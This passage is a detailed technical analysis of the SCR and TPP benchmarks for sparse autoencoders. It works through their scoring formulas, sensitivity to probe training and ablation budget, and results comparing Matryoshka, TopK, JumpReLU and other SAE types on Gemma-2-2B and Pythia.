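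They also labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the judge disagreed with them. After the revisions, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the humans was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, these values correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of latents. Both values exceed the minimum of 0.4 that the researchers had set, though the one for gender does so only narrowly. The values may also overstate the judge's agreement with humans if they come from the same examples that guided the revisions.

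SCR scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs. The cheaper, unfiltered version therefore gives broadly similar results, but about a third of the variation in one set of scores is not explained by the other. The correlation could be lower among SAEs of similar design, which are the ones developers most often need to compare.

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. They report that the latents chosen by attribution to the gender probe were interpretable and matched the intended concept, according to both human and language-model evaluation. This evidence supports dropping the judge, although part of it comes from the same kind of judge. Without the judge, no step checks what the deleted latents respond to, so an SAE can score well if deleting N latents stops the biased probe from using gender, even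 if nobody could recognise gender in any of them.

### What a deletion does to the probe

The evaluator zeroes the chosen set $S$ of latents and adds the reconstruction error $e$ back. By the formula for zero-ablation, the output of the biased probe, with weights $w$, changes by exactly $-\sum_{i\in S} z_i\,(d_i\cdot w)$, regardless of how well the SAE reconstructs the activation. The same formula holds for a probe that reads an average over tokens, with each latent's average activation in place of $z_i$.

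Deleting a latent can correct the biased probe's mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose that positive outputs mean "professor" and that two latents matter in the biography of a male nurse, one for "he" and one for "RN". The "he" latent has an activation of 3 and moves the probe's output by 0.5 per unit, so it contributes +1.5. The "RN" latent has an activation of 2 and moves the output by −0.6 per unit, so it contributes −1.2. The total is +0.3, and the probe wrongly classifies the nurse as a professor. Deleting the "he" latent leaves −1.2, which changes the classification to "nurse". The output changes in proportion to what the evaluator deletes, but accuracy changes only when an output crosses zero, so a deletion can weaken the gender signal considerably without changing any classifications.

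The formula has three further consequences. Latents outside $S$ affect the result only through the ranking that excluded them. The biased probe's accuracy before deletion doesn't depend on the SAE, so it is the same for every SAE for a given model and layer. The latents act through the biased probe's weights $w$, but the evaluator ranked them using the gender probe's weights $u$. If the gender probe relies mostly on names and the biased probe mostly on pronouns, the ranking will favour latents for names, even though deleting latents for pronouns would affect the biased probe more.

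Zeroing a latent can also shift every output in the same direction. If a latent has an average activation of 10 for women and 8 for men, and each unit of activation raises the biased probe's output by 0.5, zeroing it lowers the average output by 5 for women and 4 for men. Only the difference of 1 is gender signal. The shared drop of 4 has the same effect as moving the probe's decision threshold, and it can turn correct answers into wrong ones without removing any information about profession. The attribution score doesn't account for this shared drop because it includes only the difference between the groups.

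Retraining the probe would fix the problem because it could learn a new offset, and retraining made a large difference for SHIFT on Gemma. Setting the latents to their average activation instead of zero would also remove the shared shift. SCR does neither, so part of a low score may reflect a badly placed threshold rather than poorly separated concepts.

### An effect on a probe, not on the model

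The language model never runs on the edited activations in steps 4 to 6. The evaluator computes the original activations once, stores them, and subtracts latents from the stored copies. This makes the test fast, but it does not show how the same deletion would affect the model's output.

Effects on a probe and effects on the model can differ greatly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two for SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included recalling capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. For each latent, they fitted a linear probe that used the activation along the latent's decoder direction to predict the model's log-probability for the correct answer. They compared the probe's slope with the model's actual sensitivity to a small push along the same direction, which they computed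 from gradients and confirmed by applying such pushes.

For latents selected by a standard discovery method, the model's sensitivity was typically 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, so the probe overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. When deleting a single latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

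In the second comparison, the probe did worse than the 50% a coin toss would get, largely because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change. It read only the last token, and many of the latents fired only on earlier ones. An SCR probe averages over the whole text, so it doesn't miss those earlier tokens. But the probes Guo and colleagues tried that average over positions still overstated the effects overall.

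A probe can fit the data and still be wrong about how the model responds to an edit, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. Suppose that two entries of an activation vector are always equal, and that the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry will predict the output perfectly and imply that raising this entry by one raises the output by one, but changing the first entry alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, observed activations and outputs don't determine how a model responds to an edit, because the edit may move the activation in a direction in which activations never varied across the observed texts.

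The results from Guo and colleagues undermine the inference that deleting the latents ablated in SCR would stop the model itself from linking nurses with women. They don't make an SCR score wrong, since the formula above gives the effect on the biased probe exactly. Guo and colleagues did not test SCR, and their percentages don't apply to it, because their probes predict a model's output while SCR's probes predict labels that people gave to texts. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* calls SCR and TPP "causal ablation" benchmarks and treats them as evidence of "causal feature usefulness". That is accurate only if it refers to effects on a probe.

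### From accuracy to a score

Let $A_{\text{base}}$ be the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set before deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of the oracle probe. The SCR score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 0 means the deletion did not change accuracy, and a score of 1 means it raised accuracy to the oracle's level. The score is negative if the deletion lowered accuracy, and above 1 if the edited probe is more accurate than the oracle.

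On professors and nurses, Karvonen and colleagues raised the profession accuracy of a Pythia-70M probe from 0.72 to 0.91 with the SAE that did best. They don't list the oracle's accuracy. With 0.93, which is what Marks and colleagues measured for their own Pythia oracle, the score is

$$\frac{0.91-0.72}{0.93-0.72} = \frac{0.19}{0.21} \approx 0.90$$

The result depends noticeably on the oracle. If its accuracy were 0.95, the same deletion would score 0.83.

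The probe's agreement with the gender labels fell from 0.77 to 0.52 in the same experiment. The formulas from the SHIFT experiment give the accuracy on each half of the balanced set. Accuracy rose from 45% to 89% on male nurses and female professors, and fell from 99% to 93% on male professors and female nurses. The bias had been raising accuracy on the second group, so some loss was to be expected.

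Dividing by the gap is meant to put different class pairs and models on a common scale. But the gap can be small, and then the score magnifies minor changes. The table assumes an oracle accuracy of 0.93 throughout:

| Accuracy before deletion | Gap to the oracle | Change in score per point of accuracy | Score if deletion reduces the probe to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
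| 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −1.0 |
| 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −5.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −13.3 |

With 1,000 test texts, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about one percentage point. The accuracies before and after deletion are measured on the same texts, which cancels some of this error, but an error of just half a point would still move the score in the last row by 0.17.

The score's asymmetry is a larger concern, because the score can hardly rise above 1 but has no comparable lower limit. SCR averages over eight class pairs, and if seven of them scored 0.3 and the eighth was the worst case in the last row, the average would be about −1.4. The asymmetry doesn't affect how SAEs rank within one class pair, because they all share the same $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$. But in the average across pairs, those with a small gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$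 count most, although they had the least bias to remove.

### Training a probe with the right amount of bias

A biased probe is useful for this test only if it uses both attributes. If it doesn't use gender, there is no bias to remove, and if it uses only gender, deleting the gender latents leaves no signal to predict from. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a probe with 50% accuracy on one attribute and 95% on the other, and explain that deleting latents for the second can't improve accuracy on the first by much.

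For a male nurse or a female professor, any answer a biased probe gives is right about one attribute and wrong about the other, so the average of its two accuracies on the balanced set can't exceed 75%. All four biography probes in the 2024 paper averaged 74.5% or 75%, so they were almost perfect on people who fit the training pattern and differed only in which attribute they followed for everyone else.

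For the 2024 tests, the researchers looked for class pairs on which the biased probe reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 for both attributes. Because of the 75% limit, this also keeps either accuracy from exceeding 0.9, which rules out gaps even smaller than the one in the last row of the table. It is a weak safeguard, and the *SAEBench* description of SCR doesn't mention a threshold. The eight pairs in SAEBench are:

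- from the biographies: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher;
- from the Amazon reviews: books and CDs, software and electronics, pet supplies and office products, industrial and scientific products and toys.

The first two biography pairs and all the Amazon pairs come from the 2024 paper, and SAEBench added the other two biography pairs. Averaging over several pairs makes the score depend less on the peculiarities of any one, such as how much of the gender signal in nurses' biographies comes from pronouns.

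How much a probe relies on each attribute depends on how it is trained. On Gemma-2-2B, large batches left gender accuracy below 55%. Smaller batches made the probe's reliance on the attributes more even, left more room for improvement and showed clearer differences between SAEs. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary. The 2024 paper doesn't explain the effect of batch size. Training with large batches may stop before the probe has learned much about the weaker cue, because it involves fewer updates.

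The researchers settled on a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001. Karvonen and colleagues kept both for SAEBench but increased training from 5 epochs (passes through the data) to 20 and added a small penalty on large weights. They used 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens.

These settings also appear in an SAEBench result file from April 2025 on Hugging Face. The file records a TPP run, but its settings include the eight SCR pairs. The random seed is 42, and training stops after 20 epochs without improvement, though this rule can hardly take effect when training lasts only 20 epochs. The Amazon dataset's name ends in "1and5", presumably because the sentiment labels come from one-star and five-star reviews.

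Tuning a probe so that a test can tell SAEs apart is acceptable, but it means that the bias in SCR comes partly from the batch size. A different batch size could change which SAE scores best.

### The reversal on Gemma-2-2B

The usual description of SCR, in which one removes gender to improve profession, fits Pythia-70M. Its biased probes leaned on gender. On Gemma-2-2B they leaned on profession, and Karvonen and colleagues therefore turned the test around. They deleted profession latents and measured how much better the probe predicted gender. The table gives the accuracies before and after deletion, with the best SAE in each case:

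| Model and class pair | Latents deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | Gender | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | Gender | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | Profession | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | Profession | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 |

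This choice leaves a larger gap between the starting accuracy and the oracle accuracy. For Gemma on professors and nurses, profession accuracy was already 0.86, so an oracle accuracy of 0.95 would have left a gap of only 0.09. For gender, the same oracle accuracy leaves a gap of 0.31, and the rise in accuracy from 0.64 to 0.83 gives a score of 0.61. The corresponding score for architects and journalists is 0.96.

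The roles can be reversed because "spurious" is only a name for whichever attribute the evaluator deletes, and the formula works both ways. But the two directions test different things about an SAE. Gender in the biographies comes mostly from a handful of common words, while profession shows up in a much wider vocabulary, such as hospitals, degrees, specialisms, patients and publications. A small set of latents is probably less likely to cover that whole vocabulary. The figures for professors and nurses fit this explanation. Deleting gender latents on Pythia lowered gender accuracy to 0.52, almost chance, while deleting profession latents on Gemma left profession accuracy at 0.65. The figures for architects and journalists fit less well, since profession accuracy fell to 0.55 there. With two different models and only the best SAE for each, four rows aren't enough to tell whether the explanation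 is right.

SCR scores from Pythia and Gemma can therefore measure the removal of different concepts, even for the same class pair. The same could happen between two layers of one model, or between two sets of probes trained with different settings. *SAEBench* describes removing latents for one attribute, "e.g., gender", to improve accuracy on the other. It does not say what happens if a probe relies more on the other attribute. Anyone comparing scores across models would need to know which attribute's latents each evaluation deleted.

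### How many latents to delete

The ablation budget N has no natural value, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for gender. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues increased N until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant. Larger models required a larger N, and the main results for Gemma used values up to 50. This procedure weakens their conclusion that the test clearly distinguishes SAEs, because they chose N partly to produce that result.

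SAEBench reports scores at N = 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and the result file on Hugging Face also lists N = 2. Karvonen and colleagues chose N = 20 for their main results, reasoning that a person could still inspect that many latents by hand. Differences between SAE designs looked much the same from N = 5 to N = 50 but not at N = 500. Chanin treats N = 10 as the canonical setting for SCR.

A small budget tests completeness more strictly, and feature splitting lowers the score most there. Splitting matters less with a large budget, but each additional latent has a lower attribution score than the last and is less likely to concern gender. At a budget of 500, the evaluator deletes more latents than fire on a typical token in most SAEs in use, so an SAE can score well without representing gender compactly.

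## How targeted probe perturbation is scored

SCR works only on datasets in which every text has two labels that can occur in any combination, such as profession and gender. Because few datasets meet this condition, Karvonen and colleagues added TPP in 2024. TPP needs only texts sorted into several classes. It also uses only ordinary, unbiased probes, whereas SCR needs a probe that has learned both attributes, and producing one took some tuning of batch sizes. A good deletion in TPP makes one classifier worse and leaves the others intact, rather than improving a classifier as it does in SCR.

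### The procedure

SAEBench runs TPP on five professions and on five product categories: toys and games, phones and accessories, industrial and scientific products, musical instruments, and electronics. For the professions, an evaluator does the following:

1. For each profession, combine its biographies with a random mix from the other four.
2. Train one probe per profession to tell its biographies from the mix. These are one-versus-rest probes, so the accountant probe only decides whether a biography describes an accountant.
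3. Give every latent an attribution score for each probe, using the same formula as SCR, and list the N latents with the highest scores for each profession.
4. Zero the accountant latents and measure the accuracy of all five probes, without retraining them. Restore those latents, and repeat with the list for each other profession.

This gives 25 accuracies, one for every combination of a deleted list and a probe. Five measure the effect on the probe that the deletion targeted, and the other 20 measure side effects. The probe settings and the numbers of training and test texts are the same as for SCR.

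The ranking in step 3 differs from SCR's only in taking the highest signed scores rather than the highest absolute scores, because Karvonen and colleagues want to select just the latents that "actively contribute to the targeted class". The formula does not guarantee this. For example, a latent for dental terms fires less on accountants than on the mix and pushes the accountant probe towards "no". It therefore gets a positive score, like the "he" latent in SCR, and could end up on the accountant list. Deleting it would mostly hurt the dentist probe and make the SAE look worse than it is. An evaluator can prevent this by excluding latents that fire less on the target class than on the mix, but this step does not appear in the published descriptions of the ranking.

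### From accuracies to a score

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of probe $j$ before any deletion, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the evaluator deletes the latents for class $i$. The loss is $L_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$, and the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, L_{i,i} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, L_{i,j}$$

The first term is the average loss of the targeted probes, and the second is the average loss of all the others. An invented example with three professions shows the calculation:

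| Latents deleted | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Accountant | 0.75 (loss 0.20) | 0.91 (loss 0.03) | 0.95 (loss 0.01) |
| Architect | 0.93 (loss 0.02) | 0.78 (loss 0.16) | 0.92 (loss 0.04) |
| Dentist | 0.93 (loss 0.02) | 0.88 (loss 0.06) | 0.84 (loss 0.12) |

The losses on the diagonal are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.16. The six losses off the diagonal have a mean of 0.03. The score is therefore 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13. Unlike the score, the full table shows that deleting the dentist latents lowers the architect probe's accuracy by half as much as the dentist probe's, which suggests that some of those latents encode information about both professions.

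Published versions of the formula don't all give this result. SAEBench prints a mean, but it subtracts the accuracy before deletion from the accuracy after, so every loss counts as negative. The 2024 paper does the same and prints a maximum in place of the mean. For the table above, the possible readings are:

| Reading of the formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, losses positive | 0.16 − 0.03 | 0.13 |
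| Mean of accuracy changes, as SAEBench prints it | −0.16 − (−0.03) | −0.13 |
| Maximum, losses positive | 0.20 − 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Maximum of accuracy changes, as the 2024 paper prints it | −0.12 − (−0.01) | −0.11 |

The last reading makes little sense as a measure. The maximum of several negative numbers is the one closest to zero, so the score would compare the least damaged targeted probe with the least damaged untargeted one. SAEBench refers to the 2024 paper for the full account of TPP, so the maximum is probably a mistake, not a different test. The sign is only a convention, but other work uses it too. *AbsTopK* (2025) defines the change as accuracy after deletion minus accuracy before, yet describes a high score as indicating well-separated latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* avoids the confusion by describing the score in words, as the mean drop of the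 targeted probes minus the mean drop of the rest. All scores below count losses as positive.

Unlike SCR, TPP does not divide by the largest possible improvement or loss. If half the test texts belong to the target class, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A probe reduced to guessing then loses 0.45 in accuracy if it started at 0.95, but only 0.25 if it started at 0.75. Equally good removal can therefore score lower on a model whose probes started out weaker, and Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores across models.

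### One number for two properties

The loss of the targeted probes is about completeness, and the loss of the others is about isolation. Subtracting one from the other discards the information about which of them produced the score. Four invented SAEs show how much can get lost:

| SAE | Mean loss, targeted probes | Mean loss, other probes | TPP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
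| B | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

SAEs A and B have the same score, but untargeted probes lose about a fifth as much accuracy as targeted ones with A, and more than half as much with B. Someone who wanted to remove one concept and leave the rest alone would clearly prefer A. C has no side effects but scores far below B, because its deletions barely affect the targeted probes. D's deletions greatly reduce every probe's accuracy by the same amount, and its score is close to that of an SAE whose deletions do nothing.

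The subtraction also favors strong edits. If every loss in A's row doubled, the ratio of side effects to intended effects would stay the same, but the score would rise from 0.13 to 0.26. Using that ratio as the score would avoid this problem, but C would then get a perfect result despite achieving almost nothing.

Real data contain such cases. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) scores edits with the same subtraction, but it measures how accurately the language model itself labels a text, not how accurately a probe does. It reports both drops in accuracy. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 classes, one way of editing Gemma-2-2B's own neurons lowered accuracy by 0.126 on the target class and 0.013 on the other classes, for a score of 0.113. Another lowered it by 0.239 and 0.118, for a score of 0.120. The second method scored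 slightly higher even though it lowered accuracy on the other classes nine times as much. The paper also includes a version of D. On a part-of-speech task, zeroing latents lowered accuracy by 0.676 on both the target class and the other classes, for a score of 0.

The simplest remedy is to publish the two averages along with the score. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) does this, giving separate figures for the intended class, the unintended classes and the total. Most papers report only the total, which can make a change in the score hard to interpret. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) uses TPP to test whether deletions stay selective after pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. When the crudest pruning method removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights,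 the TPP score in the middle layers fell from 0.042 to 0.009. The deletions may have started to damage other concepts, as the paper's description of the test suggests, or they may equally have stopped damaging the intended one. The total is consistent with both explanations, which would lead to different conclusions about whether the SAE can still be used.

### Why a clean deletion can score low

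SAE C removes the concept weakly but cleanly, which doesn't necessarily mean that it represents the concept badly. As with SCR, deleting latents can weaken a probe's signal without changing its answers, and a confident probe can stay accurate even after much of its signal is gone. Feature splitting can also keep the loss of accuracy small. An accountant's biography may mention audits, tax, a qualification and a firm. If a wide SAE has a separate latent for each, deleting only a small number N of latents leaves the probe enough evidence to answer correctly.

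A large loss is just as hard to interpret as evidence that the information has gone, because TPP doesn't retrain its probes and so, like SCR, can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a removed concept. In TPP the shift tends to be towards "no", since the evaluator mostly deletes latents that push a probe towards "yes". A probe that comes to output "no" for every input will drop to 50% accuracy on balanced data.

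Deleting a latent can cause side effects even when the latent represents exactly one concept. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose related classes, which makes the test harder and more informative, but related classes share real features. Reviews of electronics and of phones both discuss batteries and chargers, so both probes will lose accuracy when the evaluator deletes a good latent for "battery".

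One-versus-rest probes add a smaller effect, so even an ideal SAE might not have losses of exactly zero off the diagonal. The accountant probe may use dental terms as evidence against accountancy. Deleting perfectly isolated dentist latents removes that evidence, and the probe may then misclassify some dentists as accountants. With five classes, dentists make up about a quarter of the accountant probe's negative examples. If negatives are half of the test set, this can lower the probe's accuracy by at most about 0.125. The true figure is probably far lower, because most dentists' biographies contain nothing that would suggest an accountant.

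### The 2024 results

Karvonen and colleagues first ran TPP on SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting up to 50 latents per class. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher than Standard ones. The Standard and TopK SAEs had the same training data and amount of training, so their comparison is fairly direct. The JumpReLU SAEs were already trained as part of Gemma Scope, so differences in training could account for some of their advantage.

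The researchers also found that scores improved on average as an SAE trained, as any sensible measure of SAE quality should. TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score after 10% of training (20 million tokens), whereas Standard SAEs took 31% of training. The paper's text also puts JumpReLU in the faster group, but the training curves cover only six TopK and six Standard SAEs.

TPP scores with and without the optional language-model judge had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for SCR, which supports using the cheaper version without the judge for broad comparisons. However, the scores did not agree at the start of training, when even an untrained Standard SAE scored fairly well without the judge.

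These results show that TPP can distinguish some SAE designs, but they are weaker evidence that the higher-scoring SAEs isolate concepts better, since the paper doesn't report the two losses separately. TopK SAEs might have scored higher because deleting their latents reduced the target probe's accuracy more, reduced the other probes' accuracy less, or both. The 2024 paper found that the best sparsity for TPP differed considerably from the best sparsity for SCR, so the two tests evidently measure somewhat different things.

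### Rankings that change with the ablation budget

Any fixed N favours SAEs that spread a concept over about that many latents. In SAEBench, the usual differences between designs broke down only at very large N. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, found outright reversals. They worked with images, using embeddings of ImageNet photographs from a model called CLIP, and ran TPP on 50 randomly chosen classes. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which roughly 350 to 380 fired on a given image. ClasSAE itself is an SAE that uses class labels during training to tie latents to classes, and the table includes the variant that Stępień and colleagues recommend. The scores are averages over five training runs:

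| SAE | N = 20 | N = 200 | N = 600 | Graded edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Matryoshka | 0.431 | 0.113 | 0.015 | 0.104 |
| Standard | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.430 |
| TopK | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| JumpReLU | 0.102 | 0.463 | 0.281 | 0.453 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 | 0.469 |

BatchTopK leads this group at N = 20 but drops to near the bottom at N = 600, while ClasSAE rises from last to first. BatchTopK probably drops because it represents a class with only a few latents, so a list of 600 contains mostly latents that matter for other classes. Stępień and colleagues say that ClasSAE needs more latents to represent a class, and they treat the results at N = 20 as an artifact of using so few latents.

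That is too generous if TPP is meant to test completeness, which requires a small set of latents. By that standard, ClasSAE's score of 0.064 at N = 20 is a failure. Its score of 0.517 at N = 600 shows that a large set of its latents is well isolated, which is useful for deleting a class but less useful for inspecting the latents one by one.

The test data were balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and reducing a perfect probe to guessing would lower its accuracy by only 0.5. For the figure to reach 0.517, the targeted probes must have done slightly worse than guessing on average, unless the other probes became more accurate. TPP counts this extra drop as if it were more complete removal.

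To avoid picking an N, Stępień and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing deletion with a graded edit that reduces each latent according to how closely it is tied to the class. They measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often latent $i$ fires on class $c$ with how often it fires overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{i} = \log \frac{P(\text{latent } i \text{ fires} \mid c)}{P(\text{latent } i \text{ fires})}$$

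A latent that fires on 30% of pictures of Siamese cats and 3% of all pictures has a PMI of log 10, or about 2.3. One that fires equally often on everything has a PMI of 0. The edit is

$$z_i' = z_i\,(1 - s_i), \qquad s_i = \eta \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{z_i}{q_i},\, 1\right) \cdot \frac{\max(\mathrm{PMI}_i,\, 0)}{m}$$

Here $q_i$ is the 90th percentile of the latent's activations, $m$ is the 99th percentile of the positive PMI values for the class, and $\eta$ sets the overall strength of the perturbation. The perturbation changes strongly firing latents with a high PMI the most, and barely changes latents that fire weakly or have no special connection to the class.

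This removes N, but an evaluator has to choose two percentiles and a multiplier instead. Stępień and colleagues raised $\eta$ from a default of 1 to 5. At that value, the formula as printed can make $s_i$ larger than 1, in which case the edit reverses a latent's contribution instead of removing it. Reversal is a form of steering, which Karvonen and colleagues avoided because they considered it too easy a test. The comparison is also uneven, because the edit for ClasSAE uses links between latents and classes that the SAE learned from labels, while the edit for the other SAEs uses PMI values computed after training. ClasSAE's lead over JumpReLU, 0.469 to 0.453, is small enough for this to matter.

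### Partial suppression instead of zeroing

Fereidouni and colleagues make a broader case against zeroing. A latent can fire for several concepts but at different strengths, for instance around 40 on business news and around 15 on sport. Zeroing it removes both. They propose a method called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which first estimates the probability that an activation $x$ came from the target concept $c$, assuming that all the concepts are equally common. It then shrinks the activation by that proportion:

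$$x' = \bigl(1 - P(c \mid x)\bigr)\,x$$

The edit reduces an activation of 40 to 4 if it has a 90% chance of coming from business news, and an activation of 15 to 13.5 if the chance is only 10%. Activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the latent's mean for the target concept stay unchanged, because the probability estimate is unreliable there.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with three other forms of partial suppression and with zeroing, which they call full masking. They used four Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and five datasets, and calculated the score twice, once from accuracy and once from the model's confidence in the right label. Zeroing came last in 36 of the 40 comparisons. Editing SAE latents beat editing the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP but only 19 with zeroing, so zeroing removed most of the apparent benefit of using SAEs.

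These results may not mean that SCR and TPP understate how well SAEs separate concepts by relying on zeroing, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose latents in a way that put zeroing at a disadvantage. They zeroed the latents with the highest average activation on the target concept, which may fire just as strongly on every other concept. TPP's attribution score would be near zero for latents like that, because it uses the difference between classes. APP edits every latent that fires often enough and takes all the concepts into account.

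Two of the other partial methods select latents by the same rule as zeroing, which makes the comparison fairer. Range masking removes an activation only if it is in the target concept's typical range, and adaptive dampening shrinks each activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the concept's mean. On the accuracy-based score, range masking beat zeroing in 18 of 20 cases and adaptive dampening in 16. Partial suppression therefore helps even when the latents are chosen by the same rule, though often by less than APP's results suggest.

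Any score that relies on accuracy can miss damage to categories other than the target. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, zeroing latents in one of the wider SAEs produced an accuracy-based score of 0.602, the best of the five methods for that SAE. Accuracy fell by 0.674 on the target category and by only 0.071 on the others, but confidence fell almost equally, by 0.434 on the target and 0.428 on the others. Accuracy held up in the other three categories because the correct label usually still had the highest probability. APP scored 0.601 on accuracy in the same setting, but the model's confidence on the other categories rose slightly. TPP's probes also output probabilities, so an evaluator could run the same check, but the standard score uses only accuracy.

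Partial suppression changes what the test measures. If one latent fires at 40 for business and 15 for sport, it doesn't isolate either concept, but APP can still separate them by activation strength. A high score with APP therefore shows that someone can use the SAE to remove a concept selectively, which may be all that a practical user needs. It doesn't show that each latent stands for one concept, which zeroing tests more strictly.

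## Comparisons across many autoencoders: what seems to help or harm isolation

Nobody knows what SCR or TPP score a perfect SAE would get, so a single score is hard to interpret. Comparing many SAEs under the same conditions is more informative. Most of this evidence comes from the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench. Several later papers used the two scores to judge new ways of training SAEs, or to test whether an existing SAE still works after the language model changes.

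### The SAEBench suite

The suite contains more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Besides ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, it includes Gated SAEs, whose encoder decides separately which latents fire and how strongly, and P-anneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty gets closer to a count of active latents during training. For each type, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, at three widths and with six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. A sparsity penalty doesn't set L0 directly, so some SAEs missed their target, and the results extend to an L0 of about 1,000. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The headline scores use an ablation budget of N = 20.

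With these controls, a difference in score between two SAEs of equal width and L0 on the same model must come from their type or from chance. But a type includes a training recipe, which can matter a great deal. In the first version of the suite, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training for the March 2025 release, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any type. They believe the earlier result occurred because a large share of latents never fired.

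### The Matryoshka lead and its limits

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents had the best SCR and TPP scores at an L0 between about 40 and 200, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30–40% on SCR and absorption, but most of the individual scores appear only in charts. ReLU SAEs scored worst on both SCR and TPP. The remaining five types were often hard to tell apart. Their developers had mainly tried to improve reconstruction, so better reconstruction seems to have done little to improve isolation.

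The most informative comparison is between the suite's Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, which use the same sparsity rule and differ only in Matryoshka's nested reconstruction. The nesting is therefore the likely cause of Matryoshka's lead, presumably because it reduces absorption, so that deleting a general "female" latent removes more of the gender signal. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because nobody checked whether the deleted latents were more general.

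Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the other SAEs at an L0 above 200. Their advantage may also shrink or disappear at smaller widths, according to the March 2025 update. In the TPP results of Stępień and colleagues on images, BatchTopK scored slightly higher than Matryoshka at N = 20 and much higher at N = 200.

The SCR advantage was also missing in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to Pythia-160M probably representing professions and demographics less robustly than Gemma does. This may be true for the Amazon reviews, since their 2024 probes could barely identify product categories in the even smaller Pythia-70M. It explains the biographies less well, because deleting gender latents largely repaired the profession probe even on Pythia-70M. That would have been impossible if the model represented either concept poorly.

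Another possibility is that the test removed gender from Pythia and profession from Gemma, as in the 2024 experiments. Professions have a larger vocabulary than gender, so a general latent would then have been more useful on Gemma. On Pythia, a few latents for pronouns would have been enough. Scoring both models on the removal of each concept would show whether this is right.

### Why wider SAEs score lower

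On Gemma-2-2B, SCR scores fell for most SAE types as width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar decline in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs are all JumpReLU. Both SCR and TPP scores fell as width grew from 16,000 to one million latents, in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Over the same range, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues think feature splitting explains both these improvements and the decline. A wide SAE might have one latent for "she" in medical texts and another for "she" in court reports. Each is easy to describe, but 20 such latents cover less of the concept of gender than 20 broader ones. Matryoshka SAEs keep some broad latents at any width, which would explain why they avoid the decline.

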